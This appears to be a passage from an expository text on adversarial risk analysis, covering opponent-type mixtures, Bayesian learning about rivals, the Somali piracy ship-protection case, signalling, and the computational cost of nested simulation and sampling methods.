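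In some games we cannot infer a player's level from his choices, because different levels lead to the same action. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a negotiation over dividing items in which level-0 and level-2 players make the same proposal. Brenda likewise cannot infer Charles's level from his bids if all bidders above level 0 bid half their value, but in that case she doesn't need to know it.

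A rival's depth of reasoning in one contest is also a poor predictor of his depth in another. Wang and colleagues found no correlation between players' choices in the beauty contest and the game with the boxes (−0.02). The levels read from their messages correlated weakly, at about 0.26 to 0.27, and with so few players this could be chance.

Experience may be a better guide. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. They classed a substantial share of players as level 1 or level 2, and found that people with more experience or higher cognitive ability reasoned at higher levels. A defender who uses these experiments to forecast a professional bidder, or a group that has spent a year planning an attack, should therefore give more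 weight to higher levels than the students' results suggest.

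## Rivals who reason in other ways, and learning which kind one faces

A bidder who cannot tell whether her rival reasons one step ahead or three can assign a probability to each level of reasoning. But he may instead look for an equilibrium, follow a habit, or fear losses more than he values gains.

### Three things she does not know

Suppose Daphne and Apollo are again making sealed bids for a rare book. Banks and colleagues divide what she does not know into three parts:

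- Aleatory uncertainty is doubt about how things will turn out, given both bids. If she has not examined the book, it may be torn, or it may have John Nash's notes in the margins.
- Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about what Apollo wants, what he believes and how much money he has.
- Concept uncertainty is doubt about how he gets from there to a bid. He may work out a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, or he may just bid some fraction of what the book is worth to him.

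The book's condition is the easiest to deal with. *Auctions* shows that a risk-neutral bidder needs only the book's average value. If the book is equally likely to be a torn copy worth $100 and an annotated one worth $250, she should bid as if it were worth $175. This rule fails if Apollo has examined the book and she has not. He will then bid low for a torn copy, so she will win torn copies more often than annotated ones.

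Which uncertainty matters most depends on the contest. According to *Auctions*, a defence contractor who does not know what a project will cost often faces more risk from the costs than from rival bidders. People bidding for opera tickets know how much they like opera, so their uncertainty is about the other bidders and how they decide.

### Averaging over kinds of rival

The simulation in the earlier sections covers epistemic uncertainty, because each draw is a different version of the rival's aims and beliefs. To cover concept uncertainty, the decision-maker lists the ways he might decide, makes a forecast for each, and averages the forecasts, weighting each by how probable she thinks that kind of rival is. Banks and colleagues suggest, for example, a one-third chance each that he seeks an equilibrium, is a level-0 thinker or is a level-1 thinker. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk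 Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Banks and Ríos, 2016) adds rivals who mirror her and rivals who follow Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

The air-marshal problem, in which the defender should use marshals if the probability of an attempt is above 0.3125, shows how this works. Suppose she considers four kinds of hijacker, with made-up weights:

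| Kind of hijacker | Weight | Probability that he tries | Her best reply if she were sure of him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasoning | 40% | 0.10 | No marshals |
| Equilibrium-seeking | 20% | 0.31 | Either |
| Level-1 | 20% | 0.88 | Marshals |
| Prospect-theory | 20% | 0.67 | Marshals |

A hijacker who does not reason acts on impulse, in about one year in ten. A hijacker who seeks an equilibrium knows the defender's utilities and attempts a hijacking just often enough that she does equally well with or without air marshals.

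The level-1 hijacker assumes that she ignores him and uses marshals half the time, so he puts his chance of success at 45%. With his utilities drawn from the same ranges as before, an attempt is his best choice in 88% of draws. The prospect-theory hijacker has the same beliefs, but he compares each result with staying at home and counts losses double. He attempts a hijacking in 67% of draws.

The average forecast is 0.41, so using marshals is worth 76.7 and going without them is worth 70.3. If she had planned only for the most likely kind of opponent, she would have gone without marshals.

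Her best action may even be one she would not choose if she knew which kind of opponent she faced. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks there is a 60% chance that her burglar always uses the front door and a 40% chance that he always uses the back. A guard stops every attempt at the door he watches and none at the other, while a pair of alarms stops 70% of attempts at either door. If she knew the burglar's habit, she would post the guard. Without knowing it, she has at most a 60% chance of stopping him with the guard, so she should buy the alarms.

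The weights are her own judgement, but experiments can inform them. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, identify models of step-by-step reasoning as the best available predictors of how people play one-off games in which both sides move at the same time. She should therefore give the level-k kinds more weight than the equilibrium-seeker against a human rival she will meet only once.

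### Learning from what he does

After she sees what he does, she can revise the weights by Bayes' rule. She multiplies each weight by the probability that this kind of rival would have done what he did, then rescales them to add up to 1. If a year passes without an attempt, the unreasoning hijacker's weight becomes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 before rescaling, and the level-1 hijacker's becomes 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024. After rescaling, the four weights are about 61%, 23%, 4% and 11%.

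To forecast the next year, she must also consider why he stayed at home. A level-1 or prospect-theory hijacker stayed because he valued staying more than trying, so if she faces the same group, he will stay again. Only the unreasoning hijacker and the equilibrium-seeker might still try, so her forecast probability of an attempt falls to 0.13 and she should drop the marshals. If there had been an attempt, and the group could try again, the probability would have risen to 0.81.

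Ríos Insua and colleagues treat the revised weights as a measure of how valid each model of the rival is, but only relative to the other models on the decision maker's list. If the rival decides in a way she has not considered, the least bad model will still gain weight, and after many rounds she may be nearly certain of it.

If a rival repeats himself, she can forecast his next action by counting his past ones. A simple count gives an action from years ago the same weight as yesterday's, so the forecast responds slowly when he changes his habits. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (*Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) multiply all the counts by a "forget factor" between 0 and 1 before adding each new observation. With a factor of 0.8, the forecast depends mainly on about the last five actions.

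Suppose the shopkeeper starts with a count of 1 for each door, and the burglar uses the front door ten times and then the back door three times. The simple counts are 11 and 4, so she gives the back door a probability of 27%. With the forget factor the counts are about 2.3 and 2.5, and the probability is 52%.

Gallego and colleagues tested these ideas with computer players. In one game, the decision-maker repeatedly chooses between two boxes, one worth +50 and the other −50. Her opponent keeps a running average of her choices and puts the prize in the box she has been choosing less often. A learner that ignored him lost about 20 points a round, one that counted his actions, giving older ones less weight, broke even, and a level-2 learner won about 40.

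More steps of reasoning did not always help. A level-3 player beat a level-2 opponent but did poorly against a level-1 opponent, because she overestimated his foresight. When she instead kept a model of each type of opponent and adjusted the weights as she played, most of the weight moved to the correct model.

To adjust the weights on the models, Gallego and colleagues add one to a model's count each time it predicts the opponent's action correctly. This is simpler than Bayes' rule but makes less use of the same evidence. If one model is always right and another is right half the time, their counts approach a ratio of two to one, so the second model keeps a third of the weight indefinitely. Under Bayes' rule, if the second model gives each action a probability of one half, its odds against the first halve with every round.

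Hidden information makes learning harder still. In poker, for example, a player sees her opponent's bet but often not his cards. Ganzfried (2025) shows that existing methods of modelling opponents in games with hidden information do not guarantee that the model approaches the opponent's true strategy, even if that strategy never changes.

### A rival who knows that she is learning

The defender dropped the marshals after one quiet year. A patient group that understood her method could wait a year and then attack. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) describes the same danger in cybersecurity, where an attacker who can predict how an analyst will explain his behaviour can arrange what she sees to lead her to the wrong explanation.

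She can guard against this by including the patient group among her kinds of rival. Suppose she gives it a weight of 20% and reduces the others in proportion. She would expect this group to stay quiet in the first year, so a quiet year raises its weight to 30%. The forecast for the second year is then 0.39 instead of 0.13, and she keeps the marshals. But she has to think of the trick in advance, and the group may be able to wait two years instead of one.

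A rival can sometimes exploit the decision maker even when she learns the truth about him. In another of Gallego and colleagues' games, each player can yield or hold firm. Each scores 0 if both yield and −4 if both hold firm. If only one yields, that player scores −2 and the other scores 1. The opponent was a program that estimates how the other player learns and chooses its moves to steer that learning. It held firm until a level-1 learner yielded. A level-2 learner expected the program to yield and held firm too, so both kept scoring −4.

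The learner who kept weights on several kinds of opponent correctly concluded that this one would not yield, so she yielded and scored −2, which was the best she could do against it and the result the program was designed to produce. To do better, she would have needed to convince the opponent that she would not yield either, and better forecasting would not have helped her do that.

### Crossing a city with an opponent

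In *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026) study a traveller in a network, such as the commander of a military convoy in a city during an insurgency. She has to learn about her surroundings and her opponent from the same observations. Each road she takes has a cost, and each junction gives her a payoff the first time she reaches it. She does not know these amounts in advance but has a probability distribution over them. She stops when she expects to lose more than she gains by travelling further.

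Her opponent knows all the true amounts. At each turn he can cut the payoff at one neighbouring junction by 30%, but he cannot cut the same junction twice. A Type 0 opponent cuts the best junction. A Type 1 opponent expects her to avoid that one, so he usually cuts the second best. If the best junction would still pay more than the second best after a cut, he cuts the best instead.

When she reaches a junction, she sees the cost and the payoff but not whether he has interfered. A low payoff may mean that he has cut it or that she expected too much. She compares the two explanations by Bayes' rule:

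γ = πA / [πA + (1 − π)B], where

A = q₁f(x*) + (1 − q₁)f(x) and B = q₂f(x*) + (1 − q₂)f(x)

Her probability that he is Type 0 is π, and γ is that probability after she revises it. She thinks a Type 0 opponent would have cut this junction with probability q₁, and a Type 1 opponent with probability q₂. She saw a payoff of x, which would have been x* = x/0.7 before a cut. The function f is her probability density for the uncut payoff.

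For example, suppose she expected a payoff of about 10, from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and received 7. If q₁ is 0.7, q₂ is 0.2 and π is 0.5, then γ is 0.63. γ is higher than π because a cut would reduce the expected payoff from 10 to 7, and a Type 0 opponent was more likely to cut.

Banks and colleagues then add γ to one parameter of a beta distribution for π and 1 − γ to the other. Starting from Beta(1,1), her probability that he is Type 0 rises only from 0.50 to 0.54. This update would suit an opponent who might change type at every turn. In their simulations he keeps the same type throughout, so she learns more slowly than she would with Bayes' rule, which would raise her probability to 0.63 at once. The formula for γ also leaves out a factor of 1/0.7 on f(x*), needed because a 30% cut narrows the range of possible payoffs. With the factor included, γ would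 be 0.67.

The experiment used 100 randomly generated networks, each a grid of 36 junctions and 60 roads, with higher payoffs and costs towards the north-east. Banks and colleagues ran every combination of four factors on each network, 5,400 runs in all:

- the opponent (none, Type 0 or Type 1);
- how far ahead she searches (one step, three steps, or one to four steps, looking further when recent observations have changed her expectations less);
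- her beliefs about the average amounts (accurate, 10% too low or 10% too high);
- whether she allows for an opponent.

They used analysis of variance, a standard method, to divide the variation in her net reward among these factors. The method also measures interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 1,476,596 | 65.6% |
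| Search | 44,334 | 2.0% |
| Opponent and allowing for one, together | 18,512 | 0.8% |
| Opponent and search, together | 10,049 | 0.4% |
| Opponent and beliefs, together | 2,080 | 0.1% |
| Beliefs | 1,629 | 0.1% |
| Allowing for an opponent | 831 | under 0.1% |
| Unexplained | 693,397 | 30.8% |

All the effects in the table are statistically significant, and the eight remaining interactions are not. A 10% error in the average amounts made almost no difference when there was an opponent. Searching more than one step ahead improved the results in every case.

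The traveller earned about 70 points without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Allowing for an opponent has a tiny effect overall because it raises her score when he exists and lowers it when he doesn't. Banks and colleagues put the loss from allowing for an opponent who doesn't exist at nearly 5 points and describe the gain from allowing for a real one as comparable. Their sums of squares imply that the average gain was no more than about 3.4 points, roughly a tenth of the drop in score that the opponent causes. In the single network they illustrate, the gain was much larger, with her score rising from 29.63 to 41.24.

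They did not test a traveller who knew the opponent's type, or one who kept her probability at one half throughout. The gain may therefore come mostly from expecting sabotage rather than from learning which type she faces.

The figures also suggest that she should allow for an opponent only if she thinks one is somewhat more likely than not. In the experiment she either allows for him fully or ignores him. She could instead treat "no opponent" as one more kind of rival, give it a weight, and revise that weight as the payoffs come in.

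## Longer sequences of moves and the cost of computing them

In most of the earlier examples each side moved once, but many conflicts go on longer. For example, a defender protects something, an attacker strikes or stays away, and the defender then deals with any damage. The tree for this contest has one more layer of the defender's choices, which the attacker may try to guess.

### A ship in the Gulf of Aden

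In their study of piracy off Somalia, Rios Insua and colleagues advise the owner of a Spanish tuna-fishing ship worth €7 million. She moves first and can do nothing, put one armed guard on board for €50,000, put two better-equipped guards on board for €150,000, or send the ship round the Cape of Good Hope, which costs €500,000 more and avoids the pirates. The pirates see what she has done and decide whether to attack her ship, one of three others, or none. If they capture hers, she can do nothing, pay a ransom of €2.3 million, or ask the Spanish Navy for a rescue, which costs €200,000.

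People may die along the way, and the analysts count each death on her side as €2.04 million, an estimate of the statistical value of a life in Spain. Any guards on board die in a capture. The pirates kill four of the crew if she does nothing, two people die in a rescue, and nobody else dies if she pays. Her total costs, in millions of euros, are:

| Protection | No capture | Capture, she pays | Capture, Navy | Capture, she does nothing |
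|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.30 | 4.28 | 15.16 |
| One guard | 0.05 | 4.39 | 6.37 | 17.25 |
| Two guards | 0.15 | 6.53 | 8.51 | 19.39 |
| Cape route | 0.50 | – | – | – |

She starts with the last decision. Whatever protection she bought, paying the pirates is the cheapest response to a capture, costing €1.98 million less than using the Navy. She needs no probabilities for this step, and her attitude to risk does not matter, because the analysts treat the costs as certain. Rios Insua and colleagues concede that this ignores the political harm of paying pirates, and suggest adding a cost for it. That cost would have to exceed €1.98 million to change her response.

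She can now rule out the other two responses and use the cost of paying as the cost of capture. She then averages over capture and over his choice, as usual. She thinks an attack succeeds with probability 0.40 against no guards, 0.10 against one and 0.05 against two. The analysts simulated the pirates' decision and estimated the probability of an attack at 0.1931, 0.0181 and 0.0002, respectively.

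Her utility for a cost of x million euros is −e^(cx), and the analysts try c = 0.1, 0.4 and 2. With one guard, the chance that pirates attack and succeed is 0.0181 × 0.10 = 0.00181. At c = 0.4 her expected utility is therefore

−(0.00181 × e^(0.4 × 4.39) + 0.99819 × e^(0.4 × 0.05)) = −1.0288,

which is as bad as a certain cost of ln(1.0288)/0.4, or about €71,000. The same sums for the other options give these certain costs:

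| Protection | Attack probability | c = 0.1 | c = 0.4 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1931 | €198,000 | €276,000 | €1,076,000 |
| One guard | 0.0181 | €60,000 | €71,000 | €1,278,000 |
| Two guards | 0.0002 | €150,000 | €150,000 | €900,000 |
| Cape route | 0 | €500,000 | €500,000 | €500,000 |

One guard is best at the two lower values of c and the Cape route is best at the highest, as Rios Insua and colleagues advise. But they test only three values, and the printed inputs imply that between these, from about c = 0.93 to c = 1.78, she should hire two guards.

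At c = 2, the owner would refuse a coin toss to win €500,000 or lose €250,000, and one guard is worse for her than none. The guard makes a capture about 43 times less likely, but if the pirates succeed anyway, he dies. Her cost is then €4.39 million instead of €2.30 million, which is 65 times as bad under her utility function.

Rios Insua and colleagues reject using a published attack rate because pirates use observers and informers to pick their targets. A 2009 article by Scott Carney in *Wired* gives the chance of an attack as 0.005, based on past incidents. If the owner used that figure whatever protection she had, she would sail without guards at all three values of c.

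### Deciding later and deciding now

The owner in this tree waits to see whether the pirates capture her ship and then does whatever is best for her, which is to pay. The pirates in the model do not know she will pay. The analysts assume that the pirates treat her first move as a sign of how she will respond to a capture. If she has no guards, the pirates think all three responses are equally likely on average. If she has one guard, they think there is a 59% chance she will call on the Navy and a 40% chance she will pay a ransom. If she has two, they put those chances at 90% and 9%.

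Compared with one guard, two guards halve the chance that an attack succeeds, but they cut the probability of an attack by a factor of 90. Most of that drop comes from the assumption that attackers will expect an owner who hires two guards to send for the Navy.

Suppose instead that the pirates learn she always pays. A rough calculation for pirates who strongly like gambles gives attack probabilities of about 0.7 without guards, 0.1 with one guard and 0.03 with two. At c = 0.4 she should still hire one guard, but her position is now as bad as paying about €165,000 for certain, up from €71,000, and that increase is more than the guard's cost.

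She might therefore decide never to pay and always to call the Navy. If she tells nobody, this only hurts her, because the pirates behave as before and a capture costs her €1.98 million more. With one guard and c = 0.4, her certain cost rises from €71,000 to €102,000.

If the pirates know about the resolution and believe it, however, none of them would attack the ship in the simulation, and it could sail without a guard. They would lose whether or not they captured it. Each attack costs them about €30,000, and the analysts assume that they value a pirate's life at €250,000. A capture followed by a Navy rescue kills five of them and leaves them €1.28 million worse off, while a failed attack kills two and leaves them €530,000 worse off.

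She will have trouble convincing the pirates that she won't pay, because they can work out that once they hold the ship, paying is still cheaper for her than refusing. To be believed, she has to make paying impossible or expensive, for instance by signing a contract under which she forfeits more than €1.98 million if she pays.

An analyst can add a commitment not to pay to the tree as extra branches at the first decision, such as "no guards, free to pay" and "no guards, bound not to pay". Each branch gets its own forecast, and the bound branches have no payment option at the end. At c = 0.4, binding herself and sailing without guards is better for the owner than the best unbound plan if the commitment lowers the probability of an attack on an unguarded ship from 19% to below about 1.6%. She should bind herself only if she thinks the pirates will hear of it, believe it and act on it almost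 every time.

### What her move gives away

Hiring a guard can also reveal information that the owner would prefer to hide from the pirates. Suppose a third of the ships in the Gulf carry cargo that would bring a ransom of €4 million, and the rest would bring €1 million. The pirates cannot see the cargo, but they know that 90% of the owners with valuable cargo hire a guard and only 30% of the others do.

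By Bayes' rule, a guarded ship carries valuable cargo with probability

(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3) = 0.6,

and an unguarded one with probability 0.07. The pirates therefore expect a ransom of €2.8 million from a guarded ship and €1.2 million from an unguarded one. If the guard halves their chance of success from 40% to 20%, an attack brings them €560,000 on average with the guard on board and €480,000 without him. Unless failure costs them enough, hiring him attracts them.

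Rios and Rios Insua give the general form. Let v be what she knows and he does not. After he sees her do d, his belief about v is

p_A(v|d) ∝ p_A(v) × p_A(d|v),

where ∝ means "in proportion to". She has to estimate both factors on the right. The first is what he believed before she moved. The second is how likely he thinks she would be to do d if v were true, which means working out how he sees her decision, and so brings back the regress of beliefs. Her forecast then comes from solving his problem with these revised beliefs. She knows v herself, so in the influence diagram an arrow runs from v to her decision and none runs from v to his.

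The attacker's inference matters a good deal in their two-site example, where he overestimates Site 1. The defender's best move is to shift 15% of her resources from Site 1 to Site 2, which gives her a 63% chance of escaping unharmed. If she had assumed that he would see the move but infer nothing from it, she would have expected the 15% shift to do no better than shifting nothing. She would have shifted only 7.5% and expected a 54% chance of escaping unharmed.

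The two forecasts differ even more for a move in the other direction. If she shifts 15% from Site 2 to Site 1, an attacker who learns nothing from the shift would certainly strike Site 2. Rios and Rios Insua's attacker takes the shift as a sign that Site 1 was weak, so she gives an attack on Site 1 a probability of 0.59.

### Several attackers at once

Some defenders face different kinds of attacker who do not work together. In *Multithreat multisite protection*, Ríos Insua, Cano and colleagues (2016) advise a railway operator who is losing money to fare evaders and pickpockets. They altered the figures to protect the operator's confidentiality. Some evaders only occasionally fail to pay, and the analysts treat them as a random hazard. The operator needs one forecast for the evaders who plan together and another for the pickpockets, who form a single organised group.

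Because the two groups do not coordinate, the defender can solve each group's problem separately and multiply the probabilities. If each group has ten options, she assesses 20 probabilities for each of her security plans. If the groups coordinated, she would need 100 for each plan, one for every combination of their options.

The forecasts can still depend on each other. Pickpockets, for example, drive customers away, which changes how much fare evasion costs. When one attacker's success affects another's prospects, the defender has to forecast the attackers in order, starting with the one whose result does not depend on the other. The second attacker makes his own uncertain forecast of the first, and the defender has to model that too. Banks and colleagues extend the method to any number of opponents and suggest treating their actions as independent, given what the defender knows, to keep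 the number of combinations manageable.

### How the work grows

The piracy example requires little computation. The owner has only three levels of protection to test, and each draw requires five expected utilities, which the computer calculates by formula. The owner's final choice adds almost no computation because it only requires comparing three costs for each level of protection.

Larger problems lack convenient formulas, so the computer has to estimate the rival's expected utilities by simulation too, which nests one simulation inside another. For each of her actions, the computer draws many versions of the rival. For each version, it tries every action he could take, and for each of those it draws many outcomes to estimate what the action is worth to him. Solving his problem once with average inputs would be much quicker, but it can reverse her decision, as the attack-or-stay-out example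 showed.

Ekin and colleagues give the number of samples as

|D| × [J × (|A| × Q + 2) + 2P],

where |D| and |A| are the numbers of actions open to her and to him, J is the number of versions of him, Q the number of outcomes drawn for each of his actions, and P the number drawn to evaluate each of hers. They apply the method to a simplified version of the Spanish document company's problem, with 40 levels of protection against a denial-of-service attack and 31 possible attack lengths, from 0 to 30 days. With J and Q at 1,000 and P at 10,000, the formula gives about 1.2 billion samples.

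Adding a second move by the rival takes much more computation than adding a second move by her, because she needs a separate forecast for every situation in which he might make it. If each side has ten options at each move and each attack has ten possible results, she needs ten forecasts of his first move. She needs 10,000 forecasts of his second, one for each combination of her first action, his first action, the result and her second action. In every simulation draw used to forecast his first move, the simulated rival also has to look ahead to his second.

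### Solving larger diagrams

The owner can work out her response to a capture without forecasting anything, because it depends only on the situation after the capture. The pirates' choice depends on how they think she would respond, so she has to model their view of her response before she can forecast the attack. When two moves are simultaneous, each depends on the other, so neither can be worked out first.

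*Adversarial risk analysis for bi-agent influence diagrams* (González-Ortega, Ríos Insua and Cano, 2019) provides a method for general sequences of moves by two sides, including simultaneous and repeated moves. The method represents both sides in one diagram. The computer works through it by alternately simulating the rival's decisions to forecast them and using the forecasts to optimise the decision maker's own. The paper illustrates the method with a problem of protecting critical infrastructure.

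*Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* traces the problem to Ross Shachter, who in 1986 listed influence diagrams with several decision-makers as a major open question. In 2003 Daphne Koller and Brian Milch found a way to compute Nash equilibria for such diagrams, but their method assumes common knowledge and needs a limited list of options at each step. The method of González-Ortega and colleagues does not assume common knowledge, but it also needs such a list.

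Many decisions involve a continuous range of options. A commander, for example, can send any fraction of her forces to each battlefield. To compute an answer, the analyst has to divide that range into steps, and the number of possible plans then grows very quickly.

### Spending the draws where they matter

El-Amine measures this growth in a game between two commanders, Blotto and Klink. Blotto divides her forces among battlefields in steps of 10%, and Klink sees the division and responds. She does not know how much he values each battlefield. She has 11 ways to divide her forces with two battlefields and 1,001 with five, and Klink has the same number of options. Each added battlefield also multiplies by ten the number of draws of his values and the work of averaging over outcomes.

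El-Amine then compares two ways of finding Blotto's best plan. One is exact, but works only because El-Amine chose utilities and probabilities that allow formulas for the averages. The other is selective sampling, which needs no formulas. The times are for a laptop:

| Battlefields | Plans for each side | Calculations without formulas | Exact, with formulas | Selective sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
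| 2 | 11 | 1.2 million | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 3 | 66 | 4.4 billion | 9 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 286 | 8.2 trillion | 10 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 5 | 1,001 | 10 quadrillion | 43 days | 44 hours |

Selective sampling is slower than the exact method for three battlefields, twice as fast for four and about 24 times as fast for five. Its advantage is larger in real problems, because they rarely have the formulas used in this comparison. Without those formulas, the exact method took 26 minutes for two battlefields and was infeasible for three.

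Selective sampling gives every plan a few draws, then gives most of the rest to the plans that look closest to the best or whose results vary most. Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues developed the rule for choosing among simulated designs. It sets the number of draws for a plan in proportion to (σ/δ)², where σ is the standard deviation of the plan's results and δ is how far its average lies below the highest average so far. The computer uses the same rule inside the simulation to find Klink's best reply. It repeats the whole search until one plan has won often enough to give 95% confidence that it is the most likely winner.

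The method found the true best plan in all four tests. El-Amine ran it 102 times with four battlefields, and it was right every time. In 144 further runs with other inputs, it always chose a plan with at least 95% of the best expected utility. In the railway case in the 2015 book, analysts had used a greedy search that starts from a random plan and changes one part at a time. This search also found the best plan with four battlefields, but it took 56 hours, compared with an expected 4.9 hours for selective sampling.

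The method's answer is least certain when two plans have nearly equal expected utility. With three battlefields, sending 70% of the forces to the first and 30% to the third had an expected utility of 0.066, and an 80–20 split had 0.063. El-Amine could guarantee only a 57% chance that the selected plan was the best, but the guarantee rose to 88% when the two counted as one plan. Blotto loses little expected utility by choosing the worse of the two, so she does not need extra draws to tell them apart.

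### Sampling her decisions as well

Ekin and colleagues avoid the loop over her actions by making her own decision random. Concha Bielza, Peter Müller and David Ríos Insua had introduced this technique, augmented probability simulation, for ordinary decision problems in 1999. The computer draws her action d, his action a and the outcome s together, with probability proportional to

u_D(d,a,s) × p_D(s|d,a) × p_D(a|d).

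Adding up this product over his actions and the outcomes gives the expected utility of d. The computer therefore draws each of her actions with probability proportional to its expected utility, and the one it draws most often is the best.

Sampling from such a distribution directly is usually impossible, so the computer takes a random walk through her actions:

1. Start with any action of hers, and draw an attack and an outcome for it.
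2. Propose a nearby action, draw an attack from the forecast for that action, and draw an outcome.
3. If the new outcome has a higher utility, move to the new action. If not, move with probability equal to the new utility divided by the old one.
4. Repeat many times, discard the early steps, and count how often the walk was at each action.

The computer gets each attack in step 2 by drawing one version of the rival and finding his best action, either by listing his options or by a similar walk through them.

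The utilities must be positive, because a computer cannot draw something with negative probability. The analyst can add a constant to all of them without changing her preferences, but this makes the actions harder to tell apart. In the route example, the security key scored −28.32, the safe route −89.02 and going without a key −107.13, but the worst single outcome scored about −1,807, so the analyst might add 1,810. The walk would then spend 34.2% of its time on the key, 33.1% on the safe route and 32.7% on going without, and it would take very many steps to see which share is largest.

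The remedy is to draw H outcomes instead of one at each step and compare the products of their utilities. The walk then visits each action in proportion to its expected utility raised to the power H. With H at 50, the key's share of visits in this example rises to 78%.

For the document company, Ekin and colleagues forecast that the competitor will attack for the full 30 days if it buys no protection or only the cheapest plan, of 5 gigabits per second. At 10 gigabits the forecast splits between long and short attacks, because small changes in the assumptions about him change his best action. At 15 they expect him to stay away, so paying for more gains nothing. The walk visited every plan from 15 upwards about equally often until they raised the power, when it settled on 15, the cheapest plan that deters him. They admit that an approximate answer might have been good enough, since the next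 plans up are nearly as good.

They also timed the two methods on a game in which each side chooses how much of its resources to use, from 0 to 1. For simplicity, the defender knows the attacker's aims. With choices in steps of 0.1, the nested simulation took 0.007 seconds and the random walk took 0.24. In steps of 0.01, the walk was faster, at 2.5 seconds. The nested simulation needed 717,000 outcomes for each of 101 defences, or about 73 million samples, while the walk needed at most about 5 million. In steps of 0.001, the nested simulation had not settled on an answer with 10 million outcomes for each defence.

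The formula for the number of samples in the walk contains neither |D| nor |A|, so Ekin and colleagues conclude that the amount of computation does not depend on how many options there are. That is true for a walk of a given length, but a walk through more options may have to be longer to find the peak, and the analyst needs to check that it has converged. When there are only a few options, going through them all is simpler and quicker.

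*Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* extends the random walk to any diagram with two sides, including those with continuous choices and several rounds of simultaneous moves, and applies it to a disinformation war in which the defender is a level-2 thinker.

### When the draws are too few

None of these methods removes sampling error. El-Amine points out that errors in simulating the attacker's choice can bias the defender's estimates in one direction. If the simulation sometimes picks his second-best attack by mistake, he looks less effective than he is, so she overrates her own plans and may choose the wrong one. El-Amine suggests that a cautious defender put a range around each probability in the forecast and plan for the worst value in it.

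The piracy case shows how precise a forecast sometimes has to be. At c = 2, the owner should hire two guards if pirates would attack a ship carrying them on fewer than about 0.006% of voyages, or one in 17,000, and take the Cape route if they would attack more often. The threshold is so low because a capture, which costs €6.53 million, is about 350,000 times as bad for her as paying only for the guards. With the printed attack probability of 0.0002, a capture happens once in 100,000 voyages but accounts for more than three quarters of her expected disutility.

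Rios Insua and colleagues say they used 1,000 draws, but a proportion of 1,000 draws has at most three decimal places. The printed 0.1931, 0.0181 and 0.0002 must therefore come from more draws or from an average of several runs. If the true probability of an attack on the ship with two guards is 0.0002, about four in five runs of 1,000 draws would contain no such attack. The owner would then estimate the probability as zero and wrongly hire the guards.

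With 10,000 draws, one run in seven would still contain no attack. The printed figure would correspond to two attacks, and a 95% confidence interval for the probability would run from about 0.00002 to 0.0007, which includes the threshold. With 100,000 draws she would expect 20 attacks, give or take four or five, and the threshold would correspond to only six, so she could choose the Cape route with confidence.

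She could also work this out without simulation. Pirates who strongly like gambles care only about the ransom, so they attack the ship with the best chance of one. The analysts let the chance of capturing each of the other three ships be anything from 0 to 1, and assume that the pirates have no idea how those owners would respond. The probability that such a ship's chance of yielding a ransom is below x is x² − 2x ln x. Cubing this for the three ships, and averaging over what the pirates might think of her ship, gives an attack probability of about 0.0003. Pirates who like gambles less are less inclined to attack a ship with two guards, so the printed 0.0002 is about right and the Cape route is the better choice on these inputs.

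More draws would not improve the inputs. The analysts assume that the average rival ship is easier to capture than the owner's ship with no guards, and that pirates expect the Navy to respond if they capture a ship with two guards on board. If the pirates instead expected the same response as with one guard, their probability of attacking would rise from 0.0002 to roughly 0.004. That would strengthen the case for the Cape at c = 2, but one guard would remain best at c = 0.4, because that plan beats the others by tens of thousands of euros.

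## What the tests show about forecasts and decisions made this way

Testing the method requires comparing its forecasts with an expert's direct judgements and scoring both against what the rival then does. It also requires checking whether a decision-maker gets better results with the method than with another. Researchers have attempted both comparisons, nearly always with opponents they invented.

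### A simulation of two ways to forecast

Ríos Insua and colleagues compared the two ways of forecasting on the problem in which the rival either attacks or stays out. He attacks if π, his own estimate of his chance of success, is greater than u, the value he puts on staying out.

To represent direct judgement, they imagined an expert who knows only that a defence does not make an attack more likely. They treated every pair of attack probabilities that fits this condition as equally likely. Each probability then has a variance of 1/18 (5.56 × 10⁻²), giving a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points.

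For the decomposed forecast, they let u fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and gave the two values of π, with and without a defence, the same spread as the expert's pairs. They simulated the rival 10,000 times, recorded how often he attacked, and repeated this 10,000 times. The forecasts had a variance of 2.24 × 10⁻⁵, about 2,500 times smaller. They concluded that decomposition tends to give more precise estimates.

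But the smaller figure does not measure how much anyone knows about the rival. When u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the probability that it is less than π is simply the average of π, which is 2/3 for an undefended target and 1/3 for a defended one. All 10,000 repetitions estimate these same two numbers, and they differ only because each uses a limited number of draws. The variance of a proportion p estimated from N draws is p(1 − p)/N, which here is

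(2/3 × 1/3)/10,000 = 2.22 × 10⁻⁵.

With a million draws the variance would be 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, and with four draws it would be 5.56 × 10⁻², the same as for direct judgement. These variances do not take into account the quality of the inputs.

The paper's second run confirms this. Ríos Insua and colleagues gave the defender rough averages for all three inputs, so she knew more than before, but the variance for a defended target rose to 2.35 × 10⁻⁵. The formula gives this figure, because the new inputs move the forecast from 33% to 38%, and a proportion varies more the closer it is to one half.

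A fair comparison would let the experts who supply the inputs disagree as much as the experts who judge directly. Suppose each of them is sure of his own values for π, and these values vary among experts as widely as the direct answers did. Each expert's forecast then equals his π, and the variance of the forecasts is again 5.56 × 10⁻².

Both methods lead to the same decision in this example. A decision-maker who is unsure which of the expert's pairs is right should use their averages, which are also 2/3 and 1/3, because her expected utility depends only on those averages.

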